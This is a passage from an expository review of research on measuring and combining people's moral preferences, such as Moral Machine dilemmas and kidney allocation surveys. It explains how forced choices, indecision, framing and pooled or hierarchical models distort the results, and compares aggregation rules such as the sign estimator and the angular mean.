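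The reply added unpublished data. After 13 dilemmas, Moral Machine users could open a page with nine sliders, one for each preference. The slider for age had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and its midpoint meant treating them equally. The results came from 585,531 users, all of whom had moved at least one slider:

- For four preferences, most users leaned clearly to one side: humans over pets, more lives over fewer, young over old, and people crossing legally over people crossing illegally.
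- For another four, the midpoint was the most common position: staying on course, pedestrians over passengers, fit over less fit, and women over men.
- Social status was the only clear contradiction. Users had favoured people of higher status in the dilemmas but asked for equal treatment on the slider.

Awad and colleagues suggest that the choices about status may reflect a bias that users would not want cars to act on.

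The sliders are weaker evidence than the number of users suggests. Each slider started at a position estimated from the user's own choices, so users who left it alone repeated those choices. The pattern was the same among users who had moved the slider, but the starting position could still have influenced where they set it. The users had also volunteered for the website and had just chosen between such characters in 13 dilemmas.

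Even so, the two sides disagree mainly about age. For gender, fitness and status, the most common preference in both datasets was equal treatment, so Bigman and Gray are right that forced choices give a misleading picture of what people want from cars.

### Equal treatment by which rule?

An instruction to treat people equally does not settle whom a car should hit, so *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) proposes replacing "equality" with "impartiality". The term comes from the philosopher Bernard Gert, who calls a choice impartial if a certain kind of consideration does not influence it. Suppose a car is heading for a woman and can save her only by swerving into a man. A car that always stays on course is impartial because it ignores sex, but it does not give the woman an equal chance. A random draw would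 give her an equal chance, but many people would reject equal chances if there were three people on one side and one on the other. Impartiality only rules out certain reasons, so the car needs a further rule to determine what it does.

Paulo and colleagues asked 102 people to choose between a child and an elderly person, a doctor and a homeless person, and a man and a woman. The third option was always a specific impartial rule. Depending on the version, the car would stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. People chose the impartial option 68% of the time overall, and more often when it meant staying on course (76%) than choosing at random (67%) or alternating (61%).

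| Third option | Chosen for gender | Chosen for age |
|---|---|---|
| Treat both equally (Bigman and Gray, main study) | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Ignore personal features (Bigman and Gray, second study) | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Follow a specific impartial rule (Paulo and colleagues) | 89.5% | 41.2% |

The samples differed and the last one was small, so the comparison is rough. Still, the wish to ignore gender hardly changes with the wording, while the wish to ignore age weakens considerably as the alternative becomes more concrete. Many people seem to want cars to favour the young even when they have another option. A forced question therefore distorts some preferences far more than others, and its percentages do not show which ones.

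### Wishes about a whole policy

Equal treatment is also hard to express in a forced choice because it concerns how a car behaves across many crashes. Flanigan and Si model this problem by giving each person several priorities, each of which ranks decision rules, meaning policies that settle every possible case. A person can apply "save as many people as possible" to one crash at a time, but under "no group should suffer a disproportionate share of the harm", the right choice in one crash depends on what the car does in the others.

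Suppose a town will build two clinics, and a resident thinks the North district should get 60% of them because 60% of the population lives there. One formula in Flanigan and Si's paper scores each policy by squaring the difference between each district's actual and ideal share, adding up the squares and putting a minus sign in front of the total.

| Policy | North's share | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Both clinics in North | 100% | −0.32 |
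| One clinic in each district | 50% | −0.02 |
| Both clinics in South | 0% | −0.72 |

The resident clearly prefers one clinic in each district. But suppose a researcher asks her only where the first clinic should go. If the second clinic goes to South, putting the first in North raises the score by 0.70. If the second goes to North, putting the first in South raises the score by 0.30. She does not know where the second will go, and if she gives both possibilities the same weight, North scores higher on average. She will therefore tend to answer "North" for the first clinic and, by the same reasoning, for the second. A model fitted to her answers would put both clinics in North.

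If she thought each district should get half, the two cases would cancel exactly, and her wish for equal shares would not affect her answers. Flanigan and Si prove that no number of answers about single cases can then reveal how much she cares about equal shares. Suppose she gives 90% of the weight to equal shares and 10% to helping North, where her family lives. Only her wish to help North affects her answers, so the fitted model puts both clinics there. This policy scores 0.1 by her own priorities, while one clinic in each district would score 0.95.

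The proof assumes that the resident treats every possible policy for the other cases as equally relevant. A real resident may know where the last few clinics went and answer accordingly. The researcher could also ask her to choose between complete policies, such as "both in North" and "one in each". That works for two clinics, but not for a policy that covers thousands of crashes or kidney transplants. Flanigan and Si suggest first asking people to describe their priorities in words, then using comparisons to estimate the weights, but they have not yet tried this with real respondents.

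### Indifferent or torn

People can also be undecided about a single case, either because they are indifferent or because they are conflicted. Flanigan and Si's model adds up a person's reasons for each option separately. She is indifferent if the reasons on both sides are weak, as when a runaway trolley will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. She is conflicted if the reasons on both sides are strong and nearly balanced, as when the trolley will hit either her mother or 1,000 strangers. Such conflicts resemble the incommensurable choices that philosophers discuss.

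A random utility model does not distinguish the two cases, because it uses only the difference in utility between the options. If the reasons add up to 0.03 for one option and 0.01 for the other in one case, and to 0.50 and 0.48 in another, the difference is 0.02 both times. With the amount of noise in Flanigan and Si's simulations, the model predicts a split of 55 to 45 in both cases.

People often seem conflicted when they make moral choices. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews with 20 members of the public about which patients should receive kidneys. Flanigan and Si searched the transcripts for signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or calling the choice difficult, and found at least one in 18 of the 20 interviews. One participant, choosing between ten more years for a patient with a dependent and twenty for a patient without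 one, said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) examined what undecided people do when they have to choose. Participants answered 15 questions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. One group of 62 could answer "flip a coin", while another group of 60 had to pick a patient.

| | More popular patient | Other patient | Flip a coin |
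|---|---|---|---|
| Coin allowed | 581 | 74 | 275 |
| Forced choice | 751 | 149 | – |

The forced group chose the more popular patient 83% of the time. If coin flips only meant indifference, a researcher could reproduce this figure from the other group's answers, either by discarding the coin flips or by counting each one as half a vote for each patient. Discarding them gives 89% and splitting them gives 77%, both significantly different from 83%.

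Undecided people also seem to lean toward the more popular patient. Assuming that forcing a choice would not have changed the other answers, about 71% of the coin flips would have gone to that patient. So a forced choice does pick up leanings that an "equal" option would hide, as its defenders say, but it also hides how many people did not want to decide. McElfresh and colleagues give the example of two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People overwhelmingly chose the lighter drinker when forced, but most preferred to flip a coin when they could. As with gender in Bigman and Gray's study, most people would rather ignore the difference, but they used it when they had to choose and had nothing else to go by.

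People may choose a coin flip because they find the patients equally deserving, think a lottery is the fairest method, or want to avoid responsibility. In a second experiment, McElfresh and colleagues gave 40 comparisons to each of 264 people, half of whom could choose a coin flip. They tested several explanations on the 106 people who used the coin at least once. The best-fitting explanation was that people flip when the patients are too similar in value for 27% of them, and that people flip when both patients have a strong claim for 21%. These classifications are uncertain because each model was fitted to only 20 answers per person. Both the group that could flip a coin and the group that had to choose generally favoured patients who were younger, drank less and had more dependents, so forcing a choice did not reverse what people valued.

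### How much damage a forced answer does

Flanigan and Si used simulations to estimate how much undecided people's answers can distort a model. Their simulated people had to choose between candidates with five features, and each person weighted the features differently. A program presented the choices and estimated the weights with a Bradley–Terry model. When undecided, some people flipped a coin, some followed the most important feature that clearly favoured one candidate, and some picked the candidate most similar to themselves.

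The researchers then used the fitted model to make decisions for each person. The table shows how much worse these decisions were than the best ones, as a percentage of the difference between the best and worst options.

| How undecided people choose | Average loss | Loss in the worst decision |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follow the most important feature | 1.1% | 17% |
| Pick the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

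The average decision was nearly as good as possible, although the estimated weights were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. In 38 of 40 simulations, people who followed their most important feature when undecided made that feature look more important than it was. The program kept asking until its estimates had settled, so more questions of the same kind would probably not have fixed this. Such errors may not matter to a council that only wants acceptable decisions in ordinary cases, but they should matter to a researcher who wants to report how much people value each feature.

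Flanigan and Si then let the simulated people say that they were undecided. With a moderate amount of indecision, a program that used these answers reduced the error in the weights to 0.014 after 100 questions, on a scale where the largest possible error is 2. When the program allowed only forced answers, the error was 0.16, even though the simulated people in that test answered exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Throwing away the undecided answers gave the largest error, 0.34. An undecided answer rules out more possible weights than a pick does, because it means that the reasons on the two sides are nearly balanced or very weak. Also asking undecided people whether they were torn or indifferent helped very little.

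These simulations favour the "undecided" option in two ways. The program chose each question to be as informative as possible, which most surveys do not do, and the simulated people reported indecision honestly. Real respondents may choose "undecided" to avoid the effort of deciding, which is the main reason for leaving the option out. Still, the program needed only about 25 questions to get the error below 0.05, so researchers have good reason to try the option with real people.

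### Asking the same question again

Someone who is unsure today may choose differently next week. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by asking people about pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs, including six that were repeated in every session with the patients and features in a different order. The analysis covered 19 people in the first of two studies and 52 in the second.

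When nearly everyone agreed on which patient should get the kidney, people almost never changed their answer when they saw the same pair again. For controversial pairs, 10% to 15% of answers differed from the person's usual choice. Only five of the 52 people in the second study answered all six repeated pairs consistently. Few of the changes can have been slips, because the survey in that study asked people to confirm each choice and they went back less than 2% of the time. They also took longer to give answers that differed from their usual choice, and changed more often when their other answers implied that they valued the two patients about equally.

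A random utility model predicts this pattern, since noise matters most when two options are nearly equal. Repeating the questions also helps distinguish disagreement between people from inconsistency in each person's answers, which a single survey can't do. One pair in the second study split the answers 53% to 47%. Under a model with one scale for everyone, that split would mean the two options were almost equal in value. But on average, people gave their usual answer to this pair 86% of the time. Someone who answered 20 repetitions by tossing a coin would average about 59%, because one side usually comes up more often by chance. The even split therefore came mostly from people who disagreed with one another and held fairly steady views.

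Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Models from two sessions by the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, only slightly more than the roughly 74% for models of two different people. Part of the disagreement comes from fitting each model to only 60 answers. Even for simulated people who followed a fixed rule, the two models agreed only about 88% of the time.

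In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on a larger scale, with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. The patients now differed in up to eight features, including years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. People departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and did so more often when each patient had an advantage on several features. Only a third of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks stayed for three sessions, and those who left may have been less consistent.

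Some of the change looked systematic. People who gave consistent answers to the repeated questions tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, which would make their early answers the better guide to their values, or they may have been working out what mattered to them, which would favor the later answers. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show why someone changed.

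Another 153 people answered the repeated questions inconsistently, and the weights fitted to their answers also changed from session to session. Models trained on each person's own answers made wrong predictions about 16 percentage points more often for these people than for the 147 most consistent people. Random changes like these matter less for a group's average, but a shared drift towards simpler choices would distort it.

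### Framing

The wording of a question can also push many people in the same direction. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, people chose between two programmes to fight a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and would otherwise save nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group read about the same outcomes described as deaths. Under the first programme, 400 people would die, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

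Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the first group's answers would give a utility gap of about 0.9 in favour of the certain option, while the second group's answers would give a gap of about 1.3 against it. Neither set of answers would reveal a problem on its own. Repeating the question wouldn't help, since people could give the same answer to the same wording every time. The researcher has to vary the wording between respondents, as Bigman and Gray did with equal treatment, and check which results hold across wordings.

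### Hypothetical and real choices

Even when questions are worded neutrally, respondents know that their answers have no consequences. Economists have studied this effect by comparing hypothetical purchases with real ones. The results differ between estimates of how many people would buy something and estimates of how people trade one feature off against another.

Suppose a survey asks someone whether she would buy a steak, and she finds it easier to say "yes" because she does not have to pay. Her stated utility for buying it is then the usual weighted sum of its features plus h, her extra willingness to buy because the question is hypothetical. This raises the stated utility of every steak relative to buying nothing, so the survey overestimates sales. But if she compares two steaks, h is added to both utilities and cancels out, so the estimated difference between them and the weights of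 their features can still be right.

Jayson Lusk and Ted Schroeder found roughly this pattern in *Are Choice Experiments Incentive Compatible?* (2004), which compared hypothetical choices between beef steaks of different quality with choices for which people had to pay. People were more likely to say they would buy a steak than to buy one, so the hypothetical answers overestimated what a steak was worth to them. But the extra amount they would pay for better quality generally did not differ significantly between the two kinds of choice. In the field experiments reported in *Using Choice Experiments to Value Non-Market Goods and Services* (2006), John List, Paramita Sinha and Michael Taylor similarly found no evidence that hypothetical questions distorted the value of individual features. Warning people about the tendency to overstate brought the number of hypothetical purchases closer to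 the number of real ones, but it may also have made their choices less consistent.

This is encouraging for forced choices between two scenarios, which measure trade-offs and not whether people want either option. But failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none, and h cancels only if it is the same for both options. An obvious risk is that people give less weight to imaginary prices than to real ones. Suppose a better steak adds 1 to utility and each real dollar of the price subtracts 0.5, so the better quality is worth $2. If each imaginary dollar subtracts only 0.25, the same quality appears to be worth $4. The trade-off between two features other than price, such as tenderness and size, would stay the same.

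In moral choices, respondents may give more weight to whatever makes them look good or feel innocent. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) tested a moral dilemma with apparently real consequences. Participants saw five mice in one cage and a single mouse in another. They believed that the five were about to receive a painful electric shock, and that pressing a button would send it to the single mouse instead. No mouse was actually shocked. Of these participants, 16% didn't press the button, while 34% of people who only imagined the situation said they wouldn't.

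The utility gap in favour of pressing the button was therefore about 1.7 in the real version and 0.7 in the hypothetical one. Both versions offered the same two options, so general enthusiasm for both would cancel out and cannot explain the difference. People in the hypothetical version may have given more weight to not causing harm themselves, relative to the number of mice, which would be an error in the trade-off. They may also have answered more noisily, which would pull the split towards 50:50 without changing the trade-off. Distinguishing these explanations takes more than one pair of options. It could be done with a survey that also varied the number of mice, because more noise would shrink all the weights in proportion, while a stronger reluctance to cause harm would change their ratio.

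The participants who faced the real choice had also answered a set of standard hypothetical dilemmas, and those answers did not predict whether they would press the button. In this case, hypothetical answers correctly predicted what the majority would do, but not how large that majority would be or which individuals would belong to it.

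## From individual choices to the values of a group

Suppose 100 residents choose between clinic Plans A and B. For 60 of them, Plan A's utility is 2 higher than Plan B's. For the other 40, it is 4 lower. Most residents prefer Plan A, but those who prefer Plan B have the stronger preference, and the average gap is

0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4,

which favours Plan B. Researchers have three main procedures for turning such answers into a statement about the town.

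1. Pool the answers. The researcher puts everyone's answers into one dataset, ignores who gave which, and fits one set of utilities, as if a single person had answered every question.
2. Fit a hierarchical model. Each resident has her own weights, and the model assumes that these weights come from a distribution that describes the group. The researcher estimates the individual weights and the distribution together. The centre of the distribution describes the average resident, and its spread describes how much residents differ.
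3. Model each person and let the models vote. The researcher fits a separate model to each resident's answers, uses it to predict how she would rank the options in a new decision, and combines the predicted rankings with a voting rule.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, each of the 60 chooses Plan A 88.1% of the time, and each of the 40 chooses it 1.8% of the time. If everyone answers equally often, Plan A's share of the choices is

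0.6 × 88.1% + 0.4 × 1.8% = 53.6%.

The logarithm of the odds (53.6 to 46.4) is 0.14, so a pooled model slightly favours Plan A. How strongly the 40 feel has little effect on the pooled result, because they already choose Plan B almost every time. Even if their gap were −100, Plan A's share would fall only to 52.8%.

Plan A also wins, 60 to 40, if each model counts as one vote. A hierarchical model can recover the average of −0.4 because it takes into account who gave each answer. A town of 100 identical residents, each with a gap of 0.14, would produce the same 53.6%. But if the researcher asked everyone the same question twice, a resident's two answers would match about 50% of the time in the identical town and 86% of the time in the divided one.

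Most hierarchical models use a normal distribution for the weights, which fits a town with two camps poorly. The average weight of −0.4 also doesn't describe any of the 100 residents.

### Comparing one person's utility with another's

The average makes sense only if a gap of 1 means the same thing for everyone. The choices cannot show this, because each person's utilities are in units of her own noise. Suppose the 40 care exactly as much as the 60 but answer with half as much noise. They would make the same choices as before, and the model would again give them a gap of −4. On a common scale their gap would be −2, and the town's average would be

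0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = +0.4.

Now Plan A has the higher average. More answers would not show which explanation is right, since both predict the same choices. The researcher has to add an assumption, usually that everybody's answers are equally noisy.

Another option is to rescale each person's utilities so that her best and worst outcomes are one unit apart. This gives everyone the same influence, but it assumes that nobody has more at stake than anyone else. With only two plans, it amounts to a majority vote. A third option is to express every preference in weeks of waiting, but a week may matter more to someone in pain.

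*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) justifies using the average by citing a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi showed that if individuals and society all follow the standard rules for choosing between gambles, and society is indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone in it is, then society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem does not determine how large each person's weight should be, so it leaves the problem of comparison unsolved.

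### Learning a group's norm from a few answers

Hierarchical models are especially useful when each person answers only a few questions. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) presents one for the Moral Machine, where a session has 13 dilemmas.

They first translated the characters into 18 abstract features, such as "female", "old", "doctor" and "non-human". Saving a female doctor therefore adds the weights for "female" and "doctor", and answers about other women also help to estimate the weight for "female". A Bradley–Terry model then uses the weights to predict whether a person makes the car swerve.

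Each person's 18 weights come from a normal distribution whose centre the paper calls the group norm. The distribution also describes which weights are correlated. If people who care a lot about infants also tend to care a lot about pregnant women, an answer about an infant changes the estimate of both weights. In one illustration, the researchers used 1,287 answers from 99 people to estimate a norm for Denmark and each person's weights.

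To test the model, they took the first 13 decisions of 10,000 randomly selected users. They drew samples of 4 to 128 users, fitted the model to each user's first eight answers and predicted the other five. They compared it with three simpler models:

| Model | Describes scenarios by | Whose weights |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | Individual characters | One set for everyone |
| Benchmark 2 | Abstract features | One set for everyone |
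| Benchmark 3 | Abstract features | A separate set for each person, with no link between people |
| Hierarchical model | Abstract features | A separate set for each person, linked by the group norm |

As the sample grew, predictions improved for every model except the third benchmark, which cannot use one person's answers to learn about another. Kim and colleagues attribute the second benchmark's improvement over the first to abstract features, the hierarchical model's lead over the second to letting people differ, and its lead over the third to the group norm.

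The model also predicted which dilemmas people would find hard. Among 1,727 American users, decisions took longer when the model's probability of swerving was close to 50%. The researchers had not used response times to fit the model, so this result supports the idea that the fitted utilities reflect something about how people decide.

Eight answers are not enough to determine 18 weights, so the model fills in the rest with values typical of the group. As a result, someone who disagrees with most people about a question she never saw will look more conventional than she is. The test also treated all the sampled users as one group, and the paper doesn't specify how a decision-maker should combine the views of people who disagree.

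In *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, Freedman (2020) fitted a distribution of weights to the kidney survey that had earlier produced a single pooled set of scores. Whenever a patient and donor joined a simulated exchange, her algorithm drew a new set of weights from this distribution and used it to rank the patients who could receive that donor's kidney. Views that differ from the average therefore sometimes determine who gets a kidney, whereas a pooled model always puts the same kind of patient first. The algorithm matched as many patients as before, and the matched patients stood higher in the sampled rankings. But the algorithm was designed to satisfy those rankings, so this doesn't show that the survey's respondents would have preferred its decisions.

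### A vote among 1.3 million models

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used the third procedure on the Moral Machine data, with 18,254,285 decisions from 1,303,778 people. The system has four steps:

1. Collect choices between pairs of outcomes. In this case, 23 numbers describe each outcome, including how many characters of each kind it involves and whether they are crossing legally.
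2. Fit a model to each voter's choices. The model has a weight for each of the 23 features, and its errors are those of Thurstone's simplest case.
3. Average the voters' weights to get one summary model. A self-driving car has only a fraction of a second to decide, which is too short to consult over a million models.
4. When a dilemma arises, choose the outcome with the highest utility in the summary model.

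The paper proves that the fourth step gives the same result as an election under many different voting rules, provided the population's rankings occur as often as the summary model predicts. In such a population, if outcome A has a higher utility than outcome B, then any ranking with A above B is at least as common as the same ranking with A and B swapped. The outcome with the highest utility must therefore win, or tie for first place, under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all outcomes alike, and never hurts an outcome when a voter ranks it higher. Most familiar rules meet these conditions, including plurality and the Borda count, so the designer doesn't have to choose between them.

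However, this guarantee applies only to the summary model's imaginary voters. In the clinic example, averaging gives a gap of −0.4 and selects Plan B, although a vote based on the residents' individual models selects Plan A. Noothigattu and colleagues therefore checked how often the shortcut agrees with a Borda count based on the individual models. In 3,000 simulated dilemmas, the two methods picked the same outcome 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten.

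These percentages measure only the loss from averaging. Nobody knows what the 1.3 million people would have chosen in those dilemmas, so the test cannot show whether the models of their choices were right. Each voter made only about 14 choices, fewer than the model has weights, so very different sets of weights can fit the same person's answers. In a simulation with artificial voters and only ten features, the group's choice based on fitted models matched its true choice 84% of the time after 30 comparisons per voter, and 92% after 100.

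The researchers acknowledge the problem and point to the hierarchical model of Kim and colleagues as a remedy. They also mention a later project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. Many voters in that project answered up to 100 questions, and the models predicted roughly 90% of their choices.

The second step also compares people by assuming that every voter's errors have the same variance. Someone who answers very consistently therefore gets larger weights and has more influence on the average. This is fair if consistency reflects strong preferences, but not if it only reflects careful reading.

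### What a pooled model guarantees

Pooling is simpler and requires fewer answers from each person, but it treats a group as one person. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia call this a "leap of faith" in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*. They therefore tested pooled models against four conditions from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences. Their results cover both the Bradley–Terry model and Thurstone's simplest case.

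| Condition | Requirement | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto efficiency | If A beats B more often than it loses to B, and has more wins and fewer losses than B against every other option, A does not rank below B | Yes |
| Monotonicity | An extra choice of A over B never lowers A, or raises B, relative to any other option | Yes |
| Pairwise majority consistency | If the majorities form a ranking, the model gives the same ranking | No |
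| Separability | If the models for two separate datasets both rank A above B, the model for the combined data does too | No |

Suppose residents choose A over B by 3 to 2, A over C by 3 to 2, and B over C by 10 to 1. A majority prefers A to both B and C. But the Bradley–Terry model puts B above A by 0.32, because B's large win over C outweighs A's narrow win over B. Among randomly generated results in which the majorities form a ranking of three options, the model's ranking differed from the majority ranking 16.6% of the time.

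Separability can fail when a town combines answers from two districts. In each district, residents choose A over C by 6 to 4. Northern residents also choose C over B by 100 to 1, and southern residents choose B over A by 100 to 1. Each district's model ranks A above C. In the combined data, C beats B and B beats A, both overwhelmingly, so the model ranks C first and A last. This ranking is sensible if the two districts share one set of preferences. If they don't, the town's model ranks C above A even though both districts prefer A. Such reversals are rare, occurring in about 1.5% of randomly generated pairs of datasets with three options.

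### Hidden differences and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, explain the first of these failures more generally. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the model. In a pooled model, this includes who is answering. They prove that if the survey asks about every pair equally often, a pooled Bradley–Terry model ranks the options by their Borda counts, or how often people choose each option over the others on average.

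This happens because the best-fitting utilities reproduce each option's actual number of wins. When every pair of options is compared equally often, the model predicts more wins for an option with a higher utility, so the option with more wins must have the higher utility. In the example with three plans, A wins 60% of its comparisons on average and B wins 65%, so B comes first. The AMCE can conflict with the majority's view for the same reason.

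This ranking sometimes matches the ranking by average utility, for instance when people's departures from the average are independent across options and follow the same bell-shaped curve for each one. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the average utilities from such data, even with unlimited answers. Their proof assumes that the answers are anonymous and that each one shows only which option the person prefers. A hierarchical model avoids the first restriction by linking answers from the same person. It also uses the noise in the answers to infer how strong preferences are, which works if it makes the right assumption about that noise.

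Whether strong preferences should count for more is a separate question. The Borda count gives less weight to extreme utilities than averaging does, which can hurt a minority with a lot at stake. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

One proposed method for detecting hidden disagreement doesn't require knowing who gave each answer. It estimates a range of utilities for each option instead of a single number, then calculates how much of the total variation comes from differences between the options. The method was tested on ratings of chatbot answers, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The share was 89% for the helpfulness ratings and 77% for the harmlessness ratings, but only 53% for the two sets combined. A low share can be a sign that one set of utilities describes the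 group badly, though it doesn't show who disagrees or why.

### The sign estimator

According to Aouad and colleagues, when the differences between scenarios follow a normal distribution, the pooled weights point in the same direction as an average of individual weights in which each person counts in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is her probability of choosing the first option. This product is largest for people who are unsure and close to zero for people who are nearly certain. On the question about Plans A and B, it is 0.105 for each of the 60 and 0.018 for each of the 40, so a resident in the majority counts about six times as much as one in the minority.

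Their alternative, the sign estimator, picks the utilities that agree with the most individual answers. It uses only which option the predicted probabilities favour, not how large those probabilities are. In the example with three plans, the ranking A, B, C agrees with 16 of the 21 answers, while the pooled model's ranking B, A, C agrees with 15. The sign estimator therefore follows the majorities and puts A first.

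The paper proves that this method recovers the order of the average utilities if people's preferences are spread symmetrically around the average. This means that for every person whose utility gap between two options is above the average gap, there is another whose gap is equally far below it. The majority then always prefers the option with the higher average utility.

The town split into groups of 60 and 40 residents does not meet this condition. The average gap is −0.4; the gap for the group of 60 is 2.4 above this average, and the gap for the group of 40 is 3.6 below it. Since 53.6% of the choices favour Plan A, the sign estimator selects Plan A, as pooling does, although Plan B has the higher average utility. The sign estimator cannot correct for a small minority with very strong preferences, which is the case that most worries critics of pooling.

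The sign estimator also did better than pooling in a test that did not impose the symmetry condition. The test used 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 questions. A language model estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one answer to the other in 43,834 pairs of chatbot answers. The pooled model's ranking differed from that of the average utilities on about 12% of the pairs, and the sign estimator's differed on 8%. Sorting people into two groups and fitting a model to each also improved on pooling, but by less, and using three or five groups made the results worse. The test shows that the sign estimator can cope with some asymmetry, but it doesn't measure how asymmetric real preferences are, because the people were simulated.

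### Minorities and strategic answers

A group may want to give minorities some influence even when their preferences are no stronger than the majority's. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined how minorities fare when a system averages people's weights, as the vote among Moral Machine models does.

The analysis treats a person's weights as an arrow. If a clinic plan has two features, the number of patients and the shortness of the wait, someone who cares only about patients has an arrow pointing east, and someone who cares only about waits has one pointing north. All arrows have the same length, so everyone has the same influence. If the features vary equally in every direction, the share of pairs on which two people disagree is the angle between their arrows divided by 180°. People whose arrows are at right angles disagree on about half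 the pairs, and people with opposite arrows disagree on all of them.

Suppose the town has two groups and everyone within a group agrees. The formulas in the paper give the following results for the average arrow:

| Angle between the groups | Minority's share of residents | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 40% | 37% |
| 90° | 20% | 16% |
| 150° | 40% | 26% |
| 150° | 20% | 6% |

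The minority always wins less than its share, and the shortfall grows with the disagreement. If the arrows are exactly opposite, the minority never wins.

The outcome is worse for the minority if people answer strategically. Suppose 60% of residents care only about the number of patients and 40% care only about short waits. If everyone is honest, the average arrow gives some weight to both. But the majority can pretend to dislike short waits, by reporting a weight of 0.75 on patients and −0.67 on short waits. The average weight on short waits is then

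0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.67 = 0,

and the system ranks plans by patients alone. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always cancel the minority's influence in this way. Whenever there is a stable outcome, in which neither group can gain by changing its report, the majority gets everything it wants. If the groups are almost opposite and similar in size, no stable outcome exists.

This analysis assumes that people report their weights directly and know roughly how everyone else will answer. Visitors to the Moral Machine didn't know how others would answer and had little reason to lie. Residents would have a reason to lie if the council announced that their answers would decide where the money goes. They could also manipulate a pooled model. In the example with three plans, B leads because it beat C by 10 to 1. If two supporters of A had falsely chosen C over B, the score would be 8 to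 3 and A would come first.

Taking the median of each weight instead of the average removes the incentive to lie in the two-group case, but then the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Picking one resident at random and following her preferences is strategy-proof. It is also proportional, since a 40% minority gets its way 40% of the time. Few people would want to make an important decision this way, although Freedman's kidney algorithm does something similar by drawing new weights for each donor.

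*The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) presents a rule, the angular mean, that achieves proportionality with a fixed set of weights and without using chance. It chooses the arrow with the smallest average squared angle to everyone's arrows. With two groups, a 40% minority wins exactly 40% of disputes, whatever the angle between the groups' arrows, and the same holds for a minority of any size. With more groups, each group is guaranteed to agree with the resulting rankings on a share of all pairs at least as large as its share of the population. The proof again assumes that features vary equally in every direction, and the guarantee holds on average over many decisions, not in each one.

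The researchers tested the rule on five datasets. In the three main ones, from the Moral Machine, a kidney survey and the Pittsburgh food charity, people's weights were similar enough that the angular mean and the ordinary average were within about 1° of each other. To create more disagreement, they kept only the two features that divided people most. The table shows how often the rankings then agreed with the least satisfied person, as a multiple of the guaranteed minimum.

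| Rule | Food donations | Kidney patients | Moral Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of weights | 1.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Angular mean | 2.8 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| Borda count in each decision | 1.7 | 11 | 4.5 |
| Proportional version of the Borda count | 5.7 | 76 | 30 |

Only the average of weights fell below the minimum. The proportional Borda count did best because it can adapt to each decision. It repeatedly picks a winner and then reduces the influence of the voters who contributed most to that win. However, it doesn't produce a set of weights that people could inspect in advance.

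The rule protects sizeable minorities much better than individuals, for whom the minimum level of agreement is very low. In the kidney data, each of the 404 people counted as a separate group, so the ranking only had to agree with each person on one pair in 404. The angular mean agreed with the least satisfied person 3.3 times as often as that, but still less than 1% of the time. A random ranking would agree with each person on about half the pairs.

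### Who belongs to the group

All these procedures describe the people who answered. If the survey in the town with 60 and 40 residents reaches the two camps in a ratio of 70 to 30, the average gap changes from −0.4 to +0.2, and Plan B loses its lead although no resident has changed their mind. If the ratio is 50 to 50, Plan A's share of the choices drops to 45% and the pooled model favours Plan B.

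The researcher can reweight the answers if she knows a trait that distinguishes the camps, such as car ownership, and how common that trait is in the town. Researchers reweighted the answers of the Moral Machine's American users in this way. Collecting more answers from the same kind of people makes the estimate more precise but no more representative.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical company whose chatbot helps students apply to college. The company asks customers whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content, so the company trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often. This is slightly more convenient for the majority but very harmful to the students who need the money. A representative sample would give those students more influence, but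 if they were still a minority, a pooled model could make the same mistake.

Pooling can also change how much each person's values count without anyone noticing, because it gives equal weight to each answer rather than each person. A resident who completes 100 comparisons has ten times as much influence as one who completes ten. Fitting a separate model to each person and giving each model one vote avoids this.

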